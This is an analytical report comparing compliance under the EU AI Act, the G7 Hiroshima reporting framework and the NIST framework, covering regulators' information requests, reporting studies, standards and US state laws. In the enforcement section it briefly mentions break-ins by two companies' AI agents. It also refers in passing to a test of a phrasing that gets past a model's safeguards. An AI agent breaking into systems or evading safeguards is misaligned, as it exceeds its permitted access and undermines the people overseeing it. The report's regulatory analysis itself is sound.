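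Outsiders can alert the AI Office, but the routes are uneven. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three:

- **Whistleblower tool.** Engineers, contractors and others who work with a model provider can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.
- **Downstream complaints.** Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission if they suspect that its provider has broken Articles 53 to 55.
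- **General complaints tool.** Anyone can use it, but it does not cover the duties on general-purpose models, and it requires identification.

A novelist who thinks a company's training summary is false therefore can't use the general tool to complain. She would have to contact the company's copyright contact, if it has one, go to court, or write to the AI Office informally.

Nobody does comparable work for the NIST framework. A company that falsely advertises that it follows the framework might face action under general consumer-protection law, and a customer might sue for breach of contract. Neither case would involve NIST, and the subcategories are so flexible that it would be hard to prove a company had not followed them.

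### The Commission's first information requests

Within a month of receiving its new powers, the Commission used them to request information from AI developers. Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv without naming the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 26 August 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them by then.

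Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

| | Safety and security | Transparency and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Not named; they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models | More than 30 companies that had not published a detailed training summary or joined informal talks with the AI Office |
| Subjects | Model safety, security, independent external evaluation, monitoring after release | Compliance with EU copyright rules; detailed summaries of training data |

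The second set shows how a public document can help a regulator. Before asking for any confidential files, officials could see online which companies had not published a training summary. They can't check for a Model Report as quickly, because most people never see one.

A missing summary is not always a breach, because a company that has released no new models since August 2025 may still be within the transition period for older ones.

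Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language news report of 11 October, conflicts with Mondaq's account on one point. It also gives a figure of more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but reports that the Commission is reviewing their replies on safety and security. Arab48 may have merged the two sets. Mondaq's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and explains why the companies were chosen.

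The letters' title also makes their legal force less clear. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and warns that they were not as simple as this suggests. Mondaq explains that a company does not have to answer a simple request about AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, but risks a fine if its answer is incorrect or misleading. Requests to model providers, however, come under Article 91, and the Act allows fines for failing to comply with those, so a provider that ignored the letter because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

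At a summit in Dublin in October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. These are the same subjects as in the August safety requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October, links the October requests to the break-ins by the two companies' agents that summer. Arab48 noted around the same time that such requests do not in themselves establish a breach or impose a penalty. It also reported that the Commission was drawing on the advice of a scientific panel of 60 experts and guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to spend doing so.

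Mätzler's advice to providers, published on 2 December, concerned these first requests, so the requests are still the best public evidence of how the AI Office works. They show that it will ask questions early and on several subjects at once. The replies are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were better than the documents companies had volunteered.

### What the first Hiroshima reports contained

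Since the OECD publishes Hiroshima reports in full, researchers can study them without special access. Bogen and colleagues combined the 24 reports available by late November 2025 with 110 survey responses and interviews. Of the 24 reporting organisations, nine were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. The lengths that Bogen and colleagues list give a median of 17.5 pages, but leading AI developers varied widely:

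| Organisation | Pages |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60 |
| OpenAI | 30 |
| Google | 28 |
| Amazon | 23 |
| Fayston Preparatory School, South Korea | 14 |
| Anthropic | 10 |

Anthropic answered 39 questions in ten pages, and a secondary school wrote a longer report. Length is a poor measure of quality, because a short report may link to long documents and a long one may repeat itself. In about a third of the reports, the organisation referred readers back to its own earlier answers.

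The greater obstacle to comparison was that the reports covered different things:

| Choice | Number of reports |
|---|---|
| **Subject** | |
| The whole company | 13 |
| A mix of company policy and particular models | 10 |
| Mainly particular models | 1 |
| **Point of view** | |
| Developer | 8 |
| Deployer | 6 |
| Mixed or other | 10 |

A customer comparing how two companies test their models might find that one describes a group-wide ethics committee and the other a particular chatbot. Telecoms operators and IT service firms tended to fit AI into their existing risk management and wrote little about the risks of frontier models. Large enterprise technology companies described their safety teams and automated tests in detail.

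Bogen and colleagues found that the reports often described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates or benchmark results. Most organisations also did not distinguish their current practices from those they were planning or piloting. These gaps were partly due to the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" A company could answer a question about privacy by confirming that it had a privacy policy, without explaining how it kept personal details out of its training data.

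The OECD's own analysis is more positive. OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* covers 20 organisations, according to its abstract. The summary in OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* describes several layers of safeguards, growing investment in safety research, and thresholds that trigger extra protection at companies with highly capable models. It also describes comparability as "sometimes limited". To show how common a practice is, it mostly uses words such as "many", "most" and "a small number" instead of counts. That is understandable with free-text answers, but it makes the findings hard to check or to compare with a later year.

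The two accounts differ partly in their aims. The OECD catalogued the practices that companies reported, while Bogen and colleagues also considered whether a reader could verify them. A company may run an excellent testing programme but describe it in a way that readers cannot verify.

### Why companies report, and the argument over ranking

Interviews by University of Tokyo researchers help to explain why the reports were so uneven. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, for 30 to 45 minutes each. They found five intended audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business partners, the general public and the company's own staff. A report meant to reassure engineers at a client company needs technical detail that would confuse a job applicant, and the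 questionnaire did not specify which audience to write for.

Interviewees were unsure how much detail to give and whether to describe a model or the company. Some thought the vagueness was useful because it allowed organisations working with small models or AI agents to take part, when a strict definition of "advanced AI" might have excluded them. Others suggested a page limit.

Many interviewees valued the work of preparing the report. Legal, technical and management staff had to agree on who was responsible for what, which several Japanese companies found difficult. Bogen and colleagues heard similar accounts of internal benefits. These benefits may be the framework's most useful effect so far, and they do not depend on outsiders reading the reports. But the evidence for them is what participants told researchers, and neither study measured whether risk management improved.

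In June 2025 the Tokyo researchers met with most of the interviewees, officials and academic experts, and presented a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants strongly objected. The OECD's summary of the first round reports the same objection, on the grounds that a ranking could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. Ema and colleagues shared much of this concern, arguing that simple scores could lead companies to focus on the score, which would undermine transparency. They proposed treating a report as "credit for transparency efforts" and leaving audits to separate schemes.

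The objection has some force, because a score based on the text would reward good writers when nobody has checked the facts. But the people objecting worked for companies that a ranking would expose. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist closer comparison for this reason, but that a company with strong practices gains little from reporting if readers can't tell it from a company with weak ones.

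Readers could be helped to compare reports without a league table. Bogen and colleagues suggest letting readers filter reports by company size, role and topic, setting minimum expectations for some questions, and showing which parts of a report an independent auditor has reviewed, when, and with what findings. The audit information would help most, because it would give readers a reason to trust one answer more than another.

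### The version 2.0 reports

The OECD's first results from version 2.0 cover 31 reports filed between June and September 2026. Its staff published two posts on them, in November and December. The tick-boxes make it possible to count. In *Governing agentic AI*, the December post, the 26 organisations that build or deploy AI agents break down as follows:

| Practice reported | Organisations | Share of 26 |
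|---|---|---|
| Specific practices to identify risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| Agents addressed in risk management over the system's life | 16 | 62% |
| Risk assessment of the whole system, including tools, data and connections | 8 | 31% |

Such a table would have been hard to produce from the first round. The last row is the most informative because an agent's risks depend heavily on what it can access. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees. It assesses what each AI tool could do without human action, so small firms can do this work too.

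The figures count what organisations wrote, so some of the other 18 may assess whole systems without having mentioned it. Each organisation also counts once, whether it runs a few research agents or has put agents into thousands of product releases. The eight could therefore account for most of the agents in use or very few, depending on whether they include the largest developers.

Version 2.0 dealt with some of the faults that researchers found in the first round and left others:

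| Fault in the first round | What version 2.0 changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion over whether to write as a developer or deployer | Recommends questions for each role | A company with several roles still has to combine them |
| Free-text answers that were hard to count | Tick-boxes alongside free text | A tick does not show how well, or how widely, a company applies a practice |
| Plans mixed with current practice | An option for "not currently implemented" in the question on controls for agents | Free-text answers can still blur the two |
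| Few measurements | A box for whether public documents summarise evaluation results | No question requires a result |
| No check on substance | Nothing | The Secretariat still checks only completeness |

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a November study of how the world's largest companies report on AI risk, also points out that a company can still complete version 2.0 by describing its risk management process without naming any risk it faces or any measure that addresses one. The study found the same gap outside the framework, where 71 of the 100 largest companies publicly reported at least one measure to reduce AI risk but rarely connected a measure to a specific risk. A reader who learns that a company filters its training data, for example, can't tell whether the filtering is meant to prevent privacy leaks, reduce bias or stop the model from helping with weapons.

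*Unmitigated?* suggests that reports use the NIST framework's 72 subcategories, or a similar set of controls, as a common list and state the risk each one addresses. Every report would then cover the same items, but the entries would not be equivalent, because the subcategories don't specify a method. Still, asking which risk a measure addresses would be a small change to the Hiroshima questionnaire and would make vague answers much easier to spot.

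### What the samples cannot show

All these studies rely on organisations that chose to report. According to Bogen and colleagues, fewer than half of the 17 members of the task force that helped design the questionnaire filed a first-round report. Neither Meta nor Mistral AI, both task force members, is among the 24 organisations in their study. The findings therefore can't show how common a practice is among AI developers in general, and they probably overstate it.

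*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, faced a similar problem. Companies that prepared a report for the index scored higher than those that did not. The reports may have contained information that the researchers could not have found themselves, or companies unwilling to write a report may be less open in general. Neither the index nor the Hiroshima studies can fully separate these two explanations.

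A company may skip a reporting scheme for reasons other than secrecy, such as having few staff to spare, seeing little benefit or preferring another channel. Anthropic did not prepare a report for the index that year, but it did respond to its initial score and file a Hiroshima report.

The number of reports is also small, so one organisation changes any percentage by about three points. The first four months of version 2.0 produced 31 reports, more than in all of 2025 but far fewer than the number of pledges at launch. *Inside AI risk management*, a November post by the OECD, gives 15 January 2027 as the cut-off for the OECD's next analytical report, so some of the missing organisations may still appear there. Comparing the two rounds would mix changes in practice with changes in the questions and in who answered them.

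Some companies were not eligible to report. Bogen and colleagues count 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations may be ineligible. Three of the 13 are EU members, and their position is unclear. Chinese developers are also ineligible. The reports therefore contain almost no information about AI development in much of Asia and Africa.

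The interviews and the survey have even narrower samples. Ema and colleagues spoke to all seven Japanese companies among the first 19 organisations but only four of the other twelve, all four American. Anthropic was among the eight they could not interview. The interviewees were mostly the people who had written the reports, and they spoke for themselves, not for their companies. Bogen and colleagues recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The general public is presumably much less aware of it, so perhaps only a few specialists read the reports that are "public in full".

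The researchers also had ties to the companies and the process. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, give unrestricted donations to Brookings. One co-author, Joshua Meltzer, worked on the study as a Brookings fellow and had joined Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. The study discloses both facts and states that donors did not influence its findings. It criticizes large developers for vague answers, which suggests that these ties did not soften it much, although readers can't know what a different team would have written.

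Ema and colleagues thank the eleven companies by name, and a Japanese official who had been a driving force behind the Hiroshima process opened their meeting. The OECD runs the framework, analyses the reports and wants more organisations to join, so it has a reason to describe the results favourably. Posts by its staff carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own.

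## Whether work done for one regime counts in another

If a company has filed a Hiroshima report and keeps good NIST records, how much of its EU work is already done depends on what it means for work to "count". The company may be able to reuse the same evidence, an authority may accept a document as sufficient, or the law may presume that the company complies.

| Meaning of "counts" | Who decides | What the company saves | Example |
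|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of evidence | The company | Repeating the work | It draws on its EU test results to answer Hiroshima question 2 |
| Acceptance | The authority | Devising its own way to show compliance | A signatory relies on the EU Code to show that it meets Article 55 |
| Presumption of conformity | The legislature | Proving its case, unless an authority disproves it | A provider of a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard |

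The difference matters most in a dispute, such as when the AI Office doubts that a developer tested its model thoroughly. The developer can show officials its Hiroshima report, but the AI Act gives that report no special standing. If the developer has signed the EU Code, it can show that it followed the Code's testing commitments, although officials may still find that it fell short. If the developer had a presumption of conformity, officials would have to prove that it fell short. No developer has that protection for a general-purpose model, because no harmonised standard covers such models yet.

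### What each text provides

The OECD and NIST both disclaim any legal effect. The OECD warns on its submission site that taking part in the Hiroshima framework "does not constitute compliance or equivalence with other frameworks". NIST makes a similar disclaimer on its list of crosswalks. Neither body could promise legal effect, because neither decides whether a company complies with the AI Act.

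The Act gives providers of general-purpose models three ways to show compliance, which ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission* reproduces:

- follow a European harmonised standard, which gives a presumption of conformity once the AI Office has found the standard suitable;
- follow a code of practice;
- use "alternative adequate means".

In its FAQ on standards, the European Commission says that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The EU Code has a weaker effect. According to the National Law Review (2025), the Commission promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than other providers. This probably means that officials check a signatory against commitments they already know, whereas another provider must first explain its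 method.

The Commission can also approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that gives the code general validity across the EU. Its August 2025 endorsement of the Code was only an opinion that the Code meets Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

Work done for one of the three instruments therefore counts in another only as reusable evidence. The closest thing to an exception is that providers who have not signed the Code can prove compliance by alternative means. Meta, for example, could organise its proof around the NIST framework. But the Commission would judge that proof against the Act, so Meta would still need to supply facts that no NIST subcategory calls for, such as the amount of training compute.

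### Where the European standards stand

The European standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it matches the law, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after that publication. An annex maps the legal requirements to the clauses of the standard. It is a kind of crosswalk with legal force, because the Commission has checked the match and the Act attaches a consequence to it.

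The standards are late. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, the Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A second request extended the deadline to August 2026. The Commission wants standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let AI standards skip the formal vote if the public consultation on a draft goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafting committee will then address comments in the next version, which it will start preparing right after publication. A company that adopts such a standard can expect a revised one.

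The first harmonised standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that providers of high-risk systems that implement the standard have a presumption of conformity with Article 17. The presumption doesn't cover the Act's other requirements for those systems.

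Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published standards from the committee and 35 in development. The number published is a misleading measure of progress because the 18 include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, and only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity so far.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus's recitals give the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates will not move if further standards are late.

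On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had also raised the transparency of the drafting process with the Commission. Transparency matters here because the people who write a harmonised standard in effect help decide what the authorities must disprove.

None of this helps a frontier developer with its models, because the Commission's ten areas all concern high-risk systems. The Canadian company from the earlier example could use EN 18286 for its CV-screening tool, but not for either model behind it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't help either. The Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match those of the Act's quality management system, and asked for a European standard instead.

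The Code's role will change if a harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears, because Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code only "initially", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Article 56, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, also directs the AI Office to encourage updates to the codes as standards emerge. A company that builds its procedures on the Code should therefore expect to revise them.

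### American state laws

Some American states have given outside frameworks a legal effect that Congress has not. Their laws work differently from a European presumption.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, names NIST's Generative AI Profile. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the Profile or another recognised risk management framework. Following the Profile is therefore not a defence by itself, and it isn't required if the company learns of the violation in certain other ways, such as through testing or a complaint. The law mainly prohibits harmful uses, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, so the defence doesn't replace any report on a model.

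It is unclear whether the Hiroshima Code of Conduct would qualify in Texas as an internationally recognised framework. A company could argue that it would, because the G7 governments agreed it, while the state could reply that the code's eleven broad actions are not a risk management framework.

Colorado's original AI law, SB 24-205, went further. According to Dhiman, it recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a defence the accused company has to prove. A company also had to find and correct the violation. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, so any crosswalk that cites the old defence needs checking against the new law.

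California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. The law doesn't name NIST or prescribe a standard, but a developer must follow its own published framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. If the framework commits the developer to a NIST practice, that voluntary practice can become enforceable in California.

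SB 53 also contains the clearest example of compliance with one regime replacing compliance with another. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text, and California treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it does so. After making that declaration, failing to follow the federal text would violate SB 53.

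A guidance document can qualify, but the October 2026 practices on control incidents probably do not, because their voluntary reports have no fixed deadline, while California requires most reports within 15 days. A report to the EU AI Office would not qualify either, because the mechanism covers only federal texts.

| Law | Outside text | Legal effect | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | EU Code | A recognised way to show compliance, but not conclusive evidence | Providers of general-purpose models |
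| AI Act | EN 18286 | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Texas | Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | No liability for a violation the company finds through internal review | Companies the state sues |
| Colorado, until the 2026 repeal | NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | Basis for an affirmative defence | Developers and deployers |
| California | Designated federal rule on incident reports | Compliance with the federal rule counts as compliance with California's | Frontier developers |

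### The OECD's due diligence guidance

The most official attempt to put the three regimes in one table is the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which is meant to help companies apply the OECD's existing standards on responsible business conduct to AI. An expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society contributed to it. Its due diligence process has six steps: set policies, identify harm, prevent or reduce it, track results, communicate, and help to remedy harm.

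Each step begins with a table of related provisions elsewhere. The table for the first step lists 18 laws, standards and frameworks. For the instruments compared here, the first two tables contain:

| Step | AI Act | Hiroshima Code of Conduct | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed responsible conduct in policies and management | Articles 9(1)–(3) and 17(1) | Parts of actions 4 and 5; action 7 | Govern |
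| 2. Identify and assess harm | Articles 9(2) and 55(1) | Actions 1, 2, 6 and 7 | Govern 1 and 4; Map 1–5 |

The table lists entries only as "related", and the OECD warns that it "is not an equivalency framework". Some entries are hard to explain. Action 7, on marking AI-generated content, appears under identifying harm, although a watermark doesn't identify harm. The NIST entry for the second step omits the Measure function, although the OECD glossary for the same guidance gives "assess" and "measure" as names for the same step. Neither table includes the EU Code, so a frontier developer would have to find the relevant commitments itself.

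The glossary is more useful than the tables because it shows where a shared word has different meanings. In the AI Act, "risk" combines the probability and severity of harm. In the NIST framework, it can cover positive as well as negative impacts. The OECD's business guidelines use the word only for harm to people, the environment and society, but include harm linked to a company's suppliers and customers. A company that merges three risk registers without noticing these differences could list a business opportunity beside a labour abuse at a data-labelling contractor.

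The OECD says companies that meaningfully apply existing AI frameworks will meet "many of the expectations" of its guidance. It sees stakeholder engagement and remedies for people who suffer harm as the main gaps in those frameworks. It does not claim that companies following its guidance will meet many of the frameworks' expectations in turn. The OECD says the guidance may help companies understand some legal requirements, but they should not rely on it as "a blueprint for compliance".

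An online tool should let companies compare national frameworks with the guidance. The planned launch date was mid-2026, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) from AusNCP, the Australian government body that promotes the OECD's business guidelines.

### Why matching provisions still need separate work

Work for a stricter regime doesn't automatically cover a looser one, because some provisions on the same subject use stronger verbs than others. Under the EU Code, a signatory has to *consider* environmental harm when it looks for systemic risks. If it decides that the harm is not systemic, a short record of that decision may be enough. Under NIST's MEASURE 2.12, the organisation *assesses and documents* the environmental impact of training and managing a model. The short EU record would fall short of this voluntary outcome, although the energy figure in the Code's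 Model Documentation Form would help. The Hiroshima questionnaire covers whether the organisation *conducts research or invests* in the subject.

Some rules apply to a whole company and others to a single system, which causes similar trouble. EN 18286 covers how a company manages quality, while Article 10 of the Act covers the data behind a particular high-risk system. The Canadian company could have excellent procedures for checking data and still have trained its CV-screening tool on biased records. Dhiman argues more generally that a control that works for the whole organisation doesn't meet a duty that applies to one system. To serve every regime, each NIST activity would need both a company-wide rule and a record for the system.

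Confidentiality may require a developer to write separate versions of the same evidence. In the earlier example of a phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards, the developer would describe one test in three ways, and someone would have to check that the descriptions are consistent.

The texts also change at different times. A crosswalk that someone finished on 1 May 2026 would have needed four corrections within six months:

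| Date | Change | Effect on the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire opens | Question numbers and some of the content are out of date |
| 27 July | The Digital Omnibus enters into force | Dates for high-risk systems are wrong |
| 14 October | EN 18286 becomes applicable | The entry for Article 17 lacks its harmonised standard |
| 16 October | US agencies publish practices on control incidents | The incident row lacks the most specific American text |

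Published comparisons can also go out of date. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) compares the Hiroshima Code with the rules of G7 members, including Canada's proposed AI and data law, which had lapsed in January 2025, a month before the article appeared. CeSIA did its mapping in June 2026, a month before the Omnibus amended the Act. The amendment gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output. A match between a Hiroshima question on labelling and Article 50 would still hold, but a company also needs to know when the duty starts to apply to its own system.

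A crosswalk should therefore record the version of each text and the date of the last check, ideally for every row. Otherwise a user can't tell whether a row is still current.

### Who wants what from interoperability

Salesforce sees the Hiroshima framework as a remedy for conflicting rules. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Goldman (2026), the company's chief ethical and humane use officer, calls regulatory fragmentation "the real threat" to responsible adoption of AI. Goldman argues that different definitions of risk and transparency cause compliance problems, and that companies need a common language, especially for AI agents. Salesforce was among the first companies to report and helped to shape version 2.0. It sells AI agents to businesses in many countries, so a single accepted format would save it money.

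The argument is sound as far as shared vocabulary goes. But a voluntary report doesn't remove any national duty, so for now it is one more document to prepare. It would reduce the work if governments adopted its terms, or if customers accepted it in place of their own questionnaires. Customers are more likely to act soon, because each can decide alone.

Ségerie and Salter make the narrower claim in *Bridging frameworks* that the Hiroshima framework complements EU law and does not replace it. This fits the texts better, because the two propose reusing work done for the more detailed regime in the less detailed one. Their post appeared in an OECD series about the framework, so its writers were unlikely to dwell on reasons not to take part.

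Habuka and Socol de la Osa, two legal scholars in Japan, find a high degree of interoperability between the G7 members' rules and the Hiroshima Code. They use "interoperable" to mean that the rules share principles and do not place conflicting demands on companies, not that a regulator in one country would accept paperwork from another. They want a common vocabulary and harmonised standards for the life cycle of AI systems. They argue that compatible rules across the G7 would spare many developers of advanced AI duplicate costs, because most of these companies are in G7 countries.

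The Brookings and CDT researchers who studied the first Hiroshima reports want the framework to have a clearer role. This is reasonable because the possible roles conflict. Regulators would need comparable and verifiable answers, but strict requirements could drive participants away if the reports are mainly meant to help companies organise their own work.

American trade associations want stability, as their February letter about the NIST framework showed, and state laws give them another reason to want it. Texas law refers to the most recent version of the Profile, so if NIST rewrites it, the defence under that law changes without a vote in the legislature. A new title using "Super Intelligence" could also lead to arguments over whether the law still refers to the same document.

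#### The fear that mapping weakens binding rules

Matching binding rules to voluntary ones could also make the binding ones look optional. A company might advertise that its Hiroshima report is "80% aligned" with EU law, and a customer or politician might conclude that little remains to be done. Dhiman calls treating a voluntary certificate as proof of legal compliance "a category error with liability consequences" and blames crosswalks that imply the instruments are interchangeable.

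OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, argues that the OECD's due diligence guidance only implies that other AI standards and laws have gaps, particularly on stakeholder engagement and remedies, when it should spell them out. A table of related provisions can make a weak framework look as complete as a strong one, because both have entries.

Supporters of mapping can correctly point out that the OECD and NIST both attach disclaimers, and that Ségerie and Salter explicitly reject replacing EU law. But a claim of alignment like the one in OpenText's press release can reach readers without the disclaimers. A better safeguard is to state the type of match, its direction and the missing elements in the table itself.

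Any wider effect on the law is harder to show. The Omnibus delayed binding duties partly because the standards were late, but those standards are voluntary and meant to support the Act. There is no comparable evidence that a NIST or Hiroshima crosswalk has weakened an EU duty.

### Proposals for reducing duplication

A company using Dhiman's single library of controls could show the same register to an ISO auditor, a customer interested in the NIST framework and an EU authority, with a different explanation for each. This is the easiest proposal to adopt because a company needs no one's permission to do it.

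The savings from a shared register depend on how badly organised the company was before. In an invented example, a safety test takes 400 hours, and staff then spend 30 hours finding the facts and 20 hours writing for each of three documents, making 550 hours in total. With a shared register, they find the facts once, spend 10 hours maintaining the register and write the three documents, making 500 hours. The company saves a third of the paperwork but only 9% of all the work. If three departments had each run their own test, the total would have been 1,350 hours, and the register would save 63%. Dhiman proposes to test his register against separate programmes, which is the comparison most favourable to it.

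The file would need labels that compliance records often lack, showing which model, system or organisation each item concerns, who may see it, and when someone last checked it.

**Common templates.** According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), the OECD was to map existing reporting frameworks to prevent duplication and then simplify the questionnaire. A common template would work best for facts that need little judgement, such as release dates, licence, input types and training compute. NIST's draft documentation templates and the EU's Model Documentation Form could use the same names and units for these. The EU form has different levels of precision for different readers, so a shared template would need both the exact figure and a rule for rounding it.

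Risk assessments are harder to standardise. A common heading such as "residual risk" would not make two companies' estimates comparable, because each company chooses its own risk tiers.

Dhiman has published his crosswalk in a machine-readable form that software can check, with a record of changes. When version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire opened, a program could have flagged every row of such a crosswalk that cited an old question, but someone would still have had to read the new question and decide whether the match held. Software can also spread errors faster. If a company's compliance tool imported the faulty "Communication of incidents" entries in the ISO table that NIST hosts, it could assign the wrong evidence to several subcategories without anyone noticing.

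Under mutual recognition, each authority would accept work that a company did for the other. California's provision on federal incident rules is a one-sided version of this. The AI Act has a limited counterpart in Article 39, which lets testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU assess high-risk systems. Those bodies still apply the EU's rules, and the article doesn't cover general-purpose models.

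There is little basis for full recognition between the three regimes. NIST doesn't approve risk assessments, so the AI Office would have no approval to recognise. The OECD checks only whether a Hiroshima report is complete, so the AI Office could not rely on that review either. Recognition would need a US federal body that receives and examines reports, or independent auditors for the OECD.

A smaller step would be possible under the current rules. When the EU Code calls for a signatory to publish a summary of its safety framework or Model Report, the signatory could link to that summary from its Hiroshima report. The AI Office would still judge whether the summary was adequate, but the signatory would publish only one account of the model's risks.
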